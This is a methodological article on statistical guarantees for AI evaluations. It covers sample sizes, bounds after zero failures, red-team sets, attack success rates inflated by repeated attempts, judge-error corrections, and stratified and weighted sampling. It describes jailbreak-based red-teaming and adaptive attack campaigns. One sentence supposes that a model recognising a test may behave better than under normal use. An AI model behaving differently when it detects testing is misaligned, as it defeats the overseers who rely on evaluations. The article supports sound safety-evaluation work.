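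These are observed averages over existing systems, not guarantees. The median system's ρ was close to that of a typical new system, but individual values mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Only three repositories have at least 40 tasks, so a sample of 40 tasks from a single repository can never include tasks from the other nine. No formula based on ρ can guarantee coverage of the pool error when samples are selected this way.

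The correction also failed for a different score, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. An earlier version of the analysis gave slightly higher coverage, 87% and 80%. It used separate templates for the pilot and the test, but some pilot and test templates came from the same original questions. Qiu therefore recommends splitting the data by original question rather than by template.

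Items can have a large ρ without sharing a source, as Qiu found in a control experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups. The estimated ρ of 0.40 predicted a 3.1-fold increase in the standard deviation, close to the measured 2.9. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary interval covered the pool score 99% of the time. The large ρ therefore came mainly from differences in subject and difficulty between the groups. Difficulty also explains much of the relation between SWE-bench tasks, where adjusting for it lowered the median ρ from 0.034 to 0.012.

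## Red-team sets and rare failures

A red-team set is a list of prompts or tasks meant to make a model do something it should not, such as give instructions for a weapon. Its items are even less like a random sample than exam questions are. Authors write some of them solely to cause a failure, and keep others because they once worked, often on an older model. Gizmodo reported that the 328 harmful prompts Anthropic used to test its model Claude 2 in 2023 included common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) found online. In adaptive tests, a person or a second model writes each prompt after reading the reply to the last one, so the items depend on the model under test, and two models rarely face the same list.

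Building a red-team set from prompts that succeeded can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to each of 2,000 prompts with probability 10%, and a team tries every prompt once and keeps the 200 or so that succeed. The success rate on this set is 100% in the run used to select it and about 10% in the next run, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer who patched the model between the two runs could easily credit the patch with the whole drop.

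An attack success rate, the share of a red-team set on which the attack works, therefore depends on the set and the testing procedure as well as on the model. It does not directly measure how often harm occurs in use. Most users send nothing like these prompts, while an attacker can search for the few that work and reuse them. A 30% success rate on 500 prompts is compatible with one harmful response in a million conversations, and also with an attacker who succeeds every day.

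### Three claims after zero failures

Suppose a grader finds no harmful responses in a model's single pass through the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used red-team set. If those prompts are the whole set of interest, the only statistical uncertainty comes from the model's own randomness. If each prompt had a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, a single pass would still produce no harmful responses 59% of the time.

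The evaluator can bound that chance without assuming anything about the prompts. If the model generates its responses independently, the probability of a clean pass is the product of the 520 chances of a harmless response. For a given average chance of harm p, this product is largest when all the chances are equal, so it is at most (1 − p)^520. This bound falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.57%. After a clean pass, she can therefore state with 95% confidence that further passes would average at most 3 harmful responses each. The bound needs no adjustment for related prompts either.

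If she drew the 520 prompts at random from a pool of 10,000, she can also bound the number of failures among the 9,480 prompts she did not run. By the exact calculation for zero errors, at most 55 of those, or 0.58%, would fail in the same pass.

Neither result limits how often attacks that nobody has written yet would succeed. A new prompt could succeed every time, just as the car that had never been driven in snow could fail whenever it snowed.

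### How much evidence a clean result carries

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur, treats a clean result as evidence between two hypotheses. (Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company.) Under one hypothesis the harm rate is p, and under the other it is half of p, a reduction that safety reports commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is

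Λ = ( (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) )^n

A clean result is weaker evidence for the lower rate when the harm is rarer. For n = 520 and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. For p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely.

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start with even odds, a test with no failures must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts when the harm rate p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. A more familiar standard requires that a model with harm rate p have at most a 5% chance of passing every prompt. This takes 299 prompts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. By the same standard, 520 prompts with no failures put an upper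 bound of 0.57% on the harm rate.

The same formula yields what Kaur calls an impossibility theorem. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, no clean result can even double the odds in favour of the lower rate if p is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for any kind of catastrophic harm this rare, developers should rely on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks, but does not claim that any particular kind is this rare.

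These calculations are correct, but two of the conclusions need qualification. According to the abstract, a clean result can outweigh a single reproduced failure, and the example is again 520 prompts at a rate of 1%. But a model with that rate would fail 5.2 prompts on average, and one with half the rate would fail 2.6. A single failure therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of almost 7, so both results in the comparison are evidence for the lower rate. The preprint mentions this reversal later. It also states that current benchmarks can support every claim in its table at a rate of 1%, but this requires 915 prompts, more than AdvBench and several of the other suites contain.

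A more serious limitation is the assumption that the prompts are approximately independent trials with a common harm rate. Red-teamers rarely produce prompts that way, but most of the sample sizes can be restated for a random sample from a fixed pool. The table gives the number of randomly chosen prompts that must all pass before the evaluator can rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

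| Failure rate to rule out | Independent draws | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 294 | 258 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 2,588 | 950 |

The published figures are therefore slightly too high for a large pool and far too high for a small one. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 0.1% means one failing prompt, and a random sample must include 950 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it. The impossibility theorem does not apply to a fixed pool, because the evaluator can score every prompt and count the failures.

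For a claim about new prompts from the same source, the upper limit on the harm rate depends on how strongly the prompts are related. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 randomly drawn templates, ten from each. For such data, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between templates. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the model raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 0.82%. If all ten prompts from a template always succeed or fail together, the limit is 5.6%. Both limits assume that the templates were drawn at random.

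### An audit of eight suites

Kaur also compares eight evaluation suites with these requirements, using only their sizes and assumed harm rates. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result would rule out a harm rate of 1% under the independence assumption. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to rule out 0.1%. At that rate, a model would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another red-team set, 73% of the time.

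The suites do not all measure harmful output. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice knowledge test, of which the audit counts a subset of 2,100 questions. Kaur acknowledges this and defends the comparison by arguing that people cite all eight suites to support deployment.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. In simulations, AdvBench had a 22.6% chance of detecting a reduction in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had an 18.7% chance. An 80% chance requires about 3,679 prompts per model. The simulations gave each model its own independent sample, but evaluators normally give both models the same prompts. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, five prompts on which the models differ are enough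 for significance at the 5% level, and about 1,340 shared prompts give an 80% chance of finding at least five.

The audit also compared two of the sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to measure how far the sets are from ordinary use. On a scale where 1 means identical wording or meaning, the average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 among benchmark prompts, depending on how Kaur represented the text, and 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Some gap is expected, because prompts on a single theme nearly always resemble one another more than they resemble a mixed collection. By two other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, which fits poorly with the preprint's description of them as partially redundant.

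Red-team prompts are meant to differ from ordinary requests, so it is more important to compare them with what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts.

### The unit of an adaptive test

When a tester reads each reply before writing the next prompt, the prompts are neither independent nor alike. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 probes. An independent repetition needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from earlier campaigns.

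The upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on whether probes or campaigns are counted as trials. If ten campaigns of 100 probes each find nothing, counting the 1,000 probes gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Counting the ten campaigns gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean campaigns.

If the attacker is a program, the evaluator can make the campaigns independent by choosing the program's random seeds. The 26% limit then holds without any assumption about the source of the prompts, because the program generates them using the evaluator's seeds. But the limit applies only to that program, with the same budget and against the same model. With human testers, the evaluator could draw ten at random from a list of available people, and the limit would apply to the people on that list.

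The strength of the evidence from a clean campaign also depends on how often such campaigns succeed against safe and unsafe models. Kaur gives an example with invented rates, in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One clean campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptably safe models, the factor is only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself make a failed attack good evidence of safety.

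Estimating the first of these rates requires a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Even then, a model that recognises when someone is testing it may behave better than the control did, which would make a campaign that finds no failures less informative than the calculation implies.

### Counting prompts or responses

Fixed prompts raise a similar problem, because the evaluator can run each of them more than once. Kaur illustrates this with the Claude 2 model card, which reports that on 4 of the 328 prompts, the model gave a response that the grader judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating the prompts as independent draws gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. If all the harmful responses came from those four prompts,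 there were between 4 and 20 of them, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

Both figures are correct. The count of prompts measures how many give an attacker a harmful response within five tries, while the rate per response measures how often a single try succeeds. The two can differ widely. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, and a prompt like that succeeds within five tries 97% of the time. The interval of 0.33% to 3.09% matters only for claims about prompts outside the 328.

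Public disclosures about AI models rarely give exact counts for harm rates. In nine of them, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

### Bounds for a single prompt

An evaluator can create independent trials for one fixed prompt by running the model on it repeatedly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that such a run produces harmful output. The exact binomial interval applies directly, but its lower limit is zero until a harmful response appears, which may take millions of runs.

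Their new method finds a positive lower limit before any such response has been observed. It uses the explicit probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. The probability of any partial response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

1. The method explores partial responses, starting with those that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful responses.
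2. When a partial response is already harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too, so the method records its probability and stops exploring that branch.
3. The sum of the recorded probabilities cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because the branches do not overlap.

The search may miss many harmful responses, which lowers the bound but never makes it false. Unlike a confidence limit, the bound holds with certainty for the given sampling settings and definition of harm.

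In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a harmful request and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses. At the highest temperature tested, the exact interval for the harmful-response rate ran from 0% to 5.2%, while the new lower bound was about 4 in 10 million. The upper limit is high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 responses. An upper limit of one in a million would require about 3.7 million responses with none harmful.

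The new bound can therefore prove that a model is not perfectly safe on a prompt, but it cannot certify that the model is safe enough. It also depends on a reliable test for harm. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, a crude criterion. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and activations, which outside evaluators often lack.

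Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability itself by importance sampling. They draw responses from a version of the model steered towards harmful behaviour, where harmful responses are common. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. This is the same kind of correction as for unevenly drawn questions. The method needs far fewer responses than ordinary sampling, but Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates have no guarantee of accuracy.

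### Forecasts from the worst prompts

Estimates for individual prompts can also help predict how a model will behave on many more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt may have a small chance of causing harm even if no harmful response has appeared so far. They estimate this chance for each prompt in a test set and use the largest values to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to cause harm.

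The forecast comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples. A prompt with probability p of producing the harmful behaviour has a score of −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest score among n prompts rises linearly with log n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with every further factor of ten, giving a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

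To test this, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

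These forecasts address a question that sampling theory cannot answer. If one query in 100,000 always caused harm and the others never did, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and the scores of the other queries would give no sign of it. The forecasts therefore rely on an assumption about the queries, that the worst cases continue the trend of the less severe ones. The experiments support this assumption for queries that one model wrote from a single instruction.

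Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This holds in their experiments, which draw both sets from the same 100,000 queries, but they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts have no error bars, which they leave to future work. A developer can use the forecasts to decide where to look next, but not as an upper limit on risk.

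### When attack success rates are comparable

Developers and researchers often compare attack success rates to show that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often fail because the two rates measure different things. Despite the name, most of these rates measure the share of goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so more attempts per goal raise the rate.

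One of their examples is a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%, against the same model. For the first attack, the researchers sampled 392 responses per prompt and counted a success if the most promising response was harmful. For the second, they sampled one response per prompt. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, a sample of 392 will contain at least one harmful response 98% of the time, so the figures do not show which attack is stronger.

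The average success rate for one attempt does not determine the rate for many. Suppose that a model always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never fails on the others. The attacker's success rate is 20% regardless of the number of attempts. If another model fails on each of the 100 prompts a fifth of the time, the rate is also 20% for one attempt, but with 49 attempts on each prompt the attacker almost certainly succeeds on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they reran part of the study. Across most sampling settings, the success rate for one response stayed near 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings made the outputs more varied.

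They also reran the unmodified prompts from a large study of 17 attack methods. With 50 tries per prompt, 83% succeeded against Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the study. The best specialised attack had a reported success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the attacks' apparent strength came from the number of tries.

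Another problem with that study is that many of its prompts did not ask for anything harmful. Some asked for tips on using dating apps, and others asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

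Errors by the judge, usually another language model that decides whether a response is harmful, can also create false differences. If the judge flags a share t of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, the expected success rate is

t · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true rate. In the paper's example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. For one it flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 46%. For the other it flags 90% and 30%, giving 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models, from 24% and 40% to 64% and 36%.

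An evaluator who knows t and f can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by t − f. She has to measure both separately for each model, since equal overall accuracy does not guarantee equal t and f. The correction also matters when the judge flags nothing. If none of 520 responses is flagged, the upper bound on the average chance of harm is 0.57% for a judge that catches every harmful response, but 0.76% for one that catches only 76% of them.

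Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. First, the quantities that the two rates estimate must be comparable, which requires a stated definition of success, a distribution of attack goals, and the resources the attacker may use. Second, the measured rates must be valid estimates of those quantities. The researchers do not apply this standard to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one reproduced example proves that a failure is possible.

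Both conditions are easier to meet for a fixed pool, where the list of prompts replaces the distribution of goals. The evaluator gives both models the same prompts, allows the same number of tries, applies the same rule for success, and corrects for the judge's errors on each model. The difference in success rates then applies only to those prompts under those rules. With adaptive attacks, the prompts differ between models, so the evaluator has to compare how often whole campaigns succeed, using the same attacker and budget against each model.

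## How to design and report an evaluation with a valid guarantee

An evaluator can ensure that the conditions behind these bounds hold, mostly through steps she takes before scoring anything. Suppose a company's AI assistant handled 50,000 customer sessions last month, and the company wants to estimate how many contained harmful advice without reading them all. The steps are the same for this log as for a benchmark.

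### The steps in order

1. State the claim and its target. "At most 1% of last month's sessions contained harmful advice" is a claim about a pool, and random sampling alone can support it. "The assistant rarely gives harmful advice" also covers next month, so it needs a linking assumption. An evaluator who writes the sentence down first cannot later switch to whichever target has the narrower interval.

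2. List the pool that matches the claim. Items missing from the list have no chance of selection, so the result does not cover them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but excludes temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attachments. The paper accordingly describes its production estimates as most representative of the traffic that remained.

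3. Fix the model, the prompt and the grader, so that each item has a definite outcome before the draw. If the evaluator wants to compare several prompts, she lists them now and accepts a wider bound. A trial on items outside the pool can expose faults that no sampling method repairs. In *AMLworld-Compact*, the prompts did not explicitly identify the transaction that the model had to judge, and 324 of the 3,753 did not contain it at all.

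4. Choose the sampling unit. If the claim counts sessions, she draws sessions. Drawing 60 customers and reading ten sessions from each may be easier, but one customer's sessions resemble each other, and the interval would have to allow for that.

5. Commit to a random seed before scoring. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and together with the list and the code it determines the sample. She records a fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. She then takes the seed from a public source that nobody could have predicted, such as the next day's lottery numbers. Otherwise she could try many seeds in private and keep a flattering sample.

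6. Set n from the width she wants. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, she needs about 300 sessions if none of them fails, 470 if one does and 630 if two do. If the true rate is 0.2%, a sample of 300 supports the claim 55% of the time and a sample of 630 does so 87% of the time.

7. Score every selected item, and count crashes, timeouts and refusals by a rule set beforehand. A refusal is a wrong answer in a test of ability but usually a pass in a test of harm. Missing results can be expensive. If 6 of 600 sessions are unreadable and the other 594 are harmless, counting the 6 as failures raises the upper limit from 0.5% to nearly 2%.

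8. Report the choices made in the earlier steps along with the result.

Published evaluations seldom record all of this. The reproducibility records of *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) come close. They include file fingerprints, random seeds, grading checks and, for one benchmark, a plan that the researchers set before examining correctness. The researchers also disclose there that they planned another study after inspecting outcomes.

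Technical failures can be hard to notice. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language-model judges graded the same responses repeatedly. At first, 99.8% of the repeat requests returned a stored copy of an earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty replies because their token limit was too low. An evaluator can catch empty replies by comparing the number of replies received with the number expected.

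The evaluator also has to report the uncertainty from sampling tasks, which the spread between runs doesn't measure. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 solved 36% of them in the paper's general setting, with a reported spread of less than one point between three runs. If the 50 tasks were a simple random sample, the confidence interval for all 500 would have a half-width of about 13 points. The paper's formal analysis assumes uniform sampling without replacement, but its benchmark leaves out problems that take only a few steps. If the researchers removed those problems before drawing the sample, the estimate applies only to the tasks that remained.

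An evaluator can correct for a non-random sample only if she knows how the items were selected. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem on 68,371 responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They sampled the responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the bias persisted while the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%.

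### Stratified sampling

The evaluator may use anything she knows about the pool before the draw. In stratified sampling, she divides it into groups called strata, draws at random within each, and weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the pool:

estimate = Σ (N_h/N) · p̂_h

variance = Σ (N_h/N)² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · S_h² / n_h

Stratum h has N_h items. The evaluator scores n_h of them and observes an error rate of p̂_h. S_h is the standard deviation of the scores in the stratum. Differences between strata do not add to the variance of the estimate, because every sample contains the planned number of items from each stratum. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses stratified sampling for this reason.

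Suppose a model fails 2% of the 8,000 short questions in a pool and 40% of the 2,000 long tasks, so its error rate on the whole pool is 9.6%. With a simple random sample of 500 items, the 95% confidence interval for that rate has a half-width of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling 400 questions and 100 tasks, in proportion to the size of each group, reduces the half-width to 2.2 points.

She can do better by sampling more heavily where the scores vary more. The best allocation, named after Neyman, makes n_h proportional to N_h · S_h. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, also divides by the square root of the cost per item. With equal costs, the rule gives 267 questions and 233 tasks, for a half-width of 1.8 points. If 5 of the questions and 93 of the tasks fail, the estimate is

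0.8 × 5/267 + 0.2 × 93/233 = 9.5%

Without the weights, 98 failures among 500 items would give 19.6%.

The allocation requires a guess at each S_h. *ReLE* estimates each S_h from a pilot sample of 5% of the stratum. If the pilot scores are also used in the final estimate, the sample size depends on the results, and an interval that assumes a fixed sample size loses its guarantee. Guesses based on earlier models avoid this problem, and a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise.

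The half-widths above use the normal approximation. For guaranteed coverage, the evaluator can compute an exact 97.5% interval in each of the two strata and combine the limits with the same weights. Both intervals contain their strata's true error rates at least 95% of the time, so the combined interval has at least 95% coverage. In the example, the combined interval is about 7% to 13%, compared with 7.7% to 11.3% from the normal formula.

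Stratification may also reduce error very little. On a fixed set of bias tests, *BiAxisBias* (2026) found that the average error of stratified samples was only 0.11 points lower than that of simple random samples. Spreading the sample over the whole set mattered much more, since samples of 200 concentrated in one part of it had an average error about 9 points higher than stratified samples of the same size.

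### Unequal probabilities

Sometimes every item should have its own chance of selection, for instance because a monitor has given each session a risk score. If item i enters the sample with probability π_i, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides its score by that probability:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ y_i / π_i

The sum covers the scored items, and y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. An item with a one-in-fifty chance of being drawn counts as 50 items if drawn and as none otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore correct on average for every pool, as long as no π_i is zero.

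Suppose an evaluator samples and scores 500 of 10,000 sessions, with selection probabilities from 2% to 50%, and finds three failures. Their selection probabilities were 50%, 20% and 2%. Each failure is weighted by the inverse of its probability, so the three count as 2, 5 and 50 failures, for an estimated total of 57, or 0.57% of sessions. One session that the monitor rated safe accounts for 50 of those 57. If she had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 0.07%.

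Favouring risky items helps to find failures, but it can also loosen the bound when none are found. If none of the 500 sampled sessions fails, the pool could still contain up to 148 failures at 95% confidence, because every failure could be a session that the risk score missed, with only a 2% chance of selection. With a simple random sample of 500, the limit would be 58.

Pinterest has used unequal sampling probabilities in production for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score, with a small constant to keep every chance above zero. Weighting the sampled items to correct for these unequal chances gives an estimate of the share of all views that went to violating content. The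 same sample gives separate estimates for countries and parts of the site.

The simplest way to sample with unequal probabilities is to select each item independently with its own probability, which statisticians call Poisson sampling. The sample size is then random. With 10,000 items and a 5% chance for each, the expected size is 500, with a standard deviation of 22. Even if the model passes every item, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of its accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, only because the sample size varies.

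*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* removes this variation with conditional Poisson sampling. In principle, the evaluator adjusts the coins so that each item keeps its intended probability of selection, then repeats all the tosses until exactly 500 items are selected. The paper proves that, for any choice of probabilities, the estimate's variance in large samples is never higher than with independent tosses. The gain is greatest when the predictions used in the estimate are poorly calibrated. But if very bad predictions also determine the probabilities, simple random sampling can beat both methods.

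*AMLworld-Compact* shows how much the weights can matter. The smaller of its two full test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. The reduced set keeps every illicit transaction and 2,502 legitimate ones. Of the legitimate ones, 363 look suspicious and were certain to be included, while each of the rest represents an average of about 474 legitimate transactions in the full set. If a model flags 1,000 illicit transactions and 10 from this last group, 99% of its flags in the reduced set are correct. But the 10 false alarms represent about 4,740 in the full set, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct there.

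The design lowered the typical error of the F1 score to between 0 and 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when legitimate transactions were drawn uniformly. But its conservative 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide. It also requires knowing in advance which transactions are illicit, and an evaluator looking for a model's failures doesn't know in advance which items the model fails.

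### Using an automated judge without trusting it

A language model can grade all 10,000 responses in a pool cheaply but not always correctly. The difference estimator starts from the judge's average and corrects it with a random sample that people have also graded:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f_j + (1/n) · Σ (y_i − f_i)

Here f is the judge's grade and y is the human's. The first sum covers the pool and the second covers the sample. Mozer points out that this estimator is the survey-sampling form of prediction-powered inference. In a simple random sample, the estimator's variance is (1 − n/N) · S_e²/n, where S_e is the standard deviation of the differences y − f. A bad judge therefore widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

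For example, a judge flags 12% of the 10,000 responses as failures. People grade a random 400, of which the judge had flagged 50, or 12.5%. They agree with 30 of those flags and find 6 failures that the judge missed, so the failure rate by human grading is 36/400, or 9%. The judge's rate in the sample is 3.5 points higher, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 responses is 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%.

The tuned version, known as PPI++ or the generalized regression estimator, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

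estimate = human average in the sample + λ · (judge's average in the pool − judge's average in the sample)

In a simple random sample, the best λ is the covariance of the human and judge grades divided by the variance of the judge's grades. Here, λ is 0.58. The table also includes the Rogan–Gladen method, which corrects the judge's rate using its estimated rates of catching failures and of flagging good responses.

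| Method | Estimated error | Approximate 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | none that is valid |
| 400 human grades alone | 9.0% | 2.8 points |
| Difference estimator | 8.5% | 2.4 points |
| Tuned difference estimator | 8.7% | 2.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.4% | 3.0 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that Rogan–Gladen always has higher large-sample variance than the plain difference estimator, and show that the tuned difference estimator is the most efficient choice for pass-or-fail grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends Rogan–Gladen with an interval that allows for uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. That method is valid, but the tuned estimator makes better use of the same human grades.

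Tuning also protects against useless predictions. Kawano and colleagues estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of 9,324 questions. With human or verified grades alone, the typical error was 8.2 points. Adding a weak predictor raised the error to about 10.5 points without tuning, but left it at or just below 8.2 with tuning. With a good predictor, the error fell to 7.4 points with or without tuning. Another method, which shares information between task types, lowered the error to 5.9 points, but its intervals rely on a statistical model of how the types are related. The average coverage of those intervals was close to 95% in these tests.

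Judges can have large biases. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found one of about 13 points on R-Judge, a safety benchmark. The interval based on the judge's grades alone was narrow but invalid. Corrected 90% intervals kept their coverage and were 16% to 20% narrower than those based on human grades alone.

The human grades used to check the judge must also come from a random sample. For each score, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's possible grades. The paper states that the agreement it found describes this sample and not the whole benchmark. An estimate of average agreement would have to weight the agreement at each grade by how often the judge gives that grade. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human grades where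 the judge is less reliable, which is also sensible provided that the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

Comparing two models requires correcting the judge's errors separately for each, as with attack success rates. If the judge overstates one model's error rate by 5 points and the other's by 1, a shared correction leaves a false difference of 4 points. Mozer derives this bias for the two arms of an experiment and notes that collecting more human grades does not reduce it.

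A company may only want to know whether the error rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on the share of responses the judge flags. If the error limit is 5% and the judge flags 80% of failures and 5% of good responses, it would flag 8.75% of the responses from a model exactly at the limit. A model passes only if the judge flags significantly less than 8.75% of its responses.

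With 400 human grades, including 20 failures, and 10,000 judge grades, Feng and colleagues' formula sets the cut-off at 6.8%, which corresponds to a true error rate of 2.4%. With the human grades alone, a model could pass with an observed rate of up to 3.2%, so this judge makes it harder for a good model to pass. If the judge flagged only 1% of good responses, the corresponding true rate would be 3.6%, and the judge would make it easier for a good model to pass. The formula assumes i.i.d. data, and with so few human-graded failures the cut-off is best treated as approximate.

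### Judges and rare failures

When failures are rare, false alarms can make up much of the measured failure rate. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation rate of 0.1% and a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items. About half of the judge's flags are then wrong, and the measured rate is nearly twice the true one. Even with 10,000 human grades, the estimated false-alarm rate would have a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the true violation rate. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction when false alarms become a noticeable share of the total.

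People can instead read everything the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags 300 of 50,000 sessions and 12 of them are real failures, that count has no sampling error. If 600 random sessions from the other 49,700 contain no failures, the judge missed at most about 250, at 95% confidence. This limit requires no assumptions about the judge, but it is loose, since 250 missed failures would be far more than the 12 found.

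The claim should name whose verdicts it treats as correct, because both language model judges and human graders disagree among themselves. Anand found that different language model judges favour different systems when they score responses one at a time, and that adding items does not reduce this disagreement. If a random sample is checked against human graders, the result depends on the choice of graders instead of the choice of judge, and the graders should work from a written standard.

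### Public and private halves

A team that publishes only a random half of its benchmark can later detect memorisation of the published items. Suppose the team writes 400 items, publishes 200 chosen at random and keeps the rest private. A year later, a new model fails 20 of the public items (10%) and 36 of the private ones (18%).

If publication made no difference to the model, it would have failed the same 56 items under any split. The team can therefore run a permutation test, which keeps the 56 failures fixed, repeats the random split many times and counts how often the private half receives 36 or more of them. If the 400 items are randomized individually, the number of failures in the private half follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the probability of 36 or more is about 1.5%. The test needs no assumption about where the items came from or how hard they are, because the team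 split them at random.

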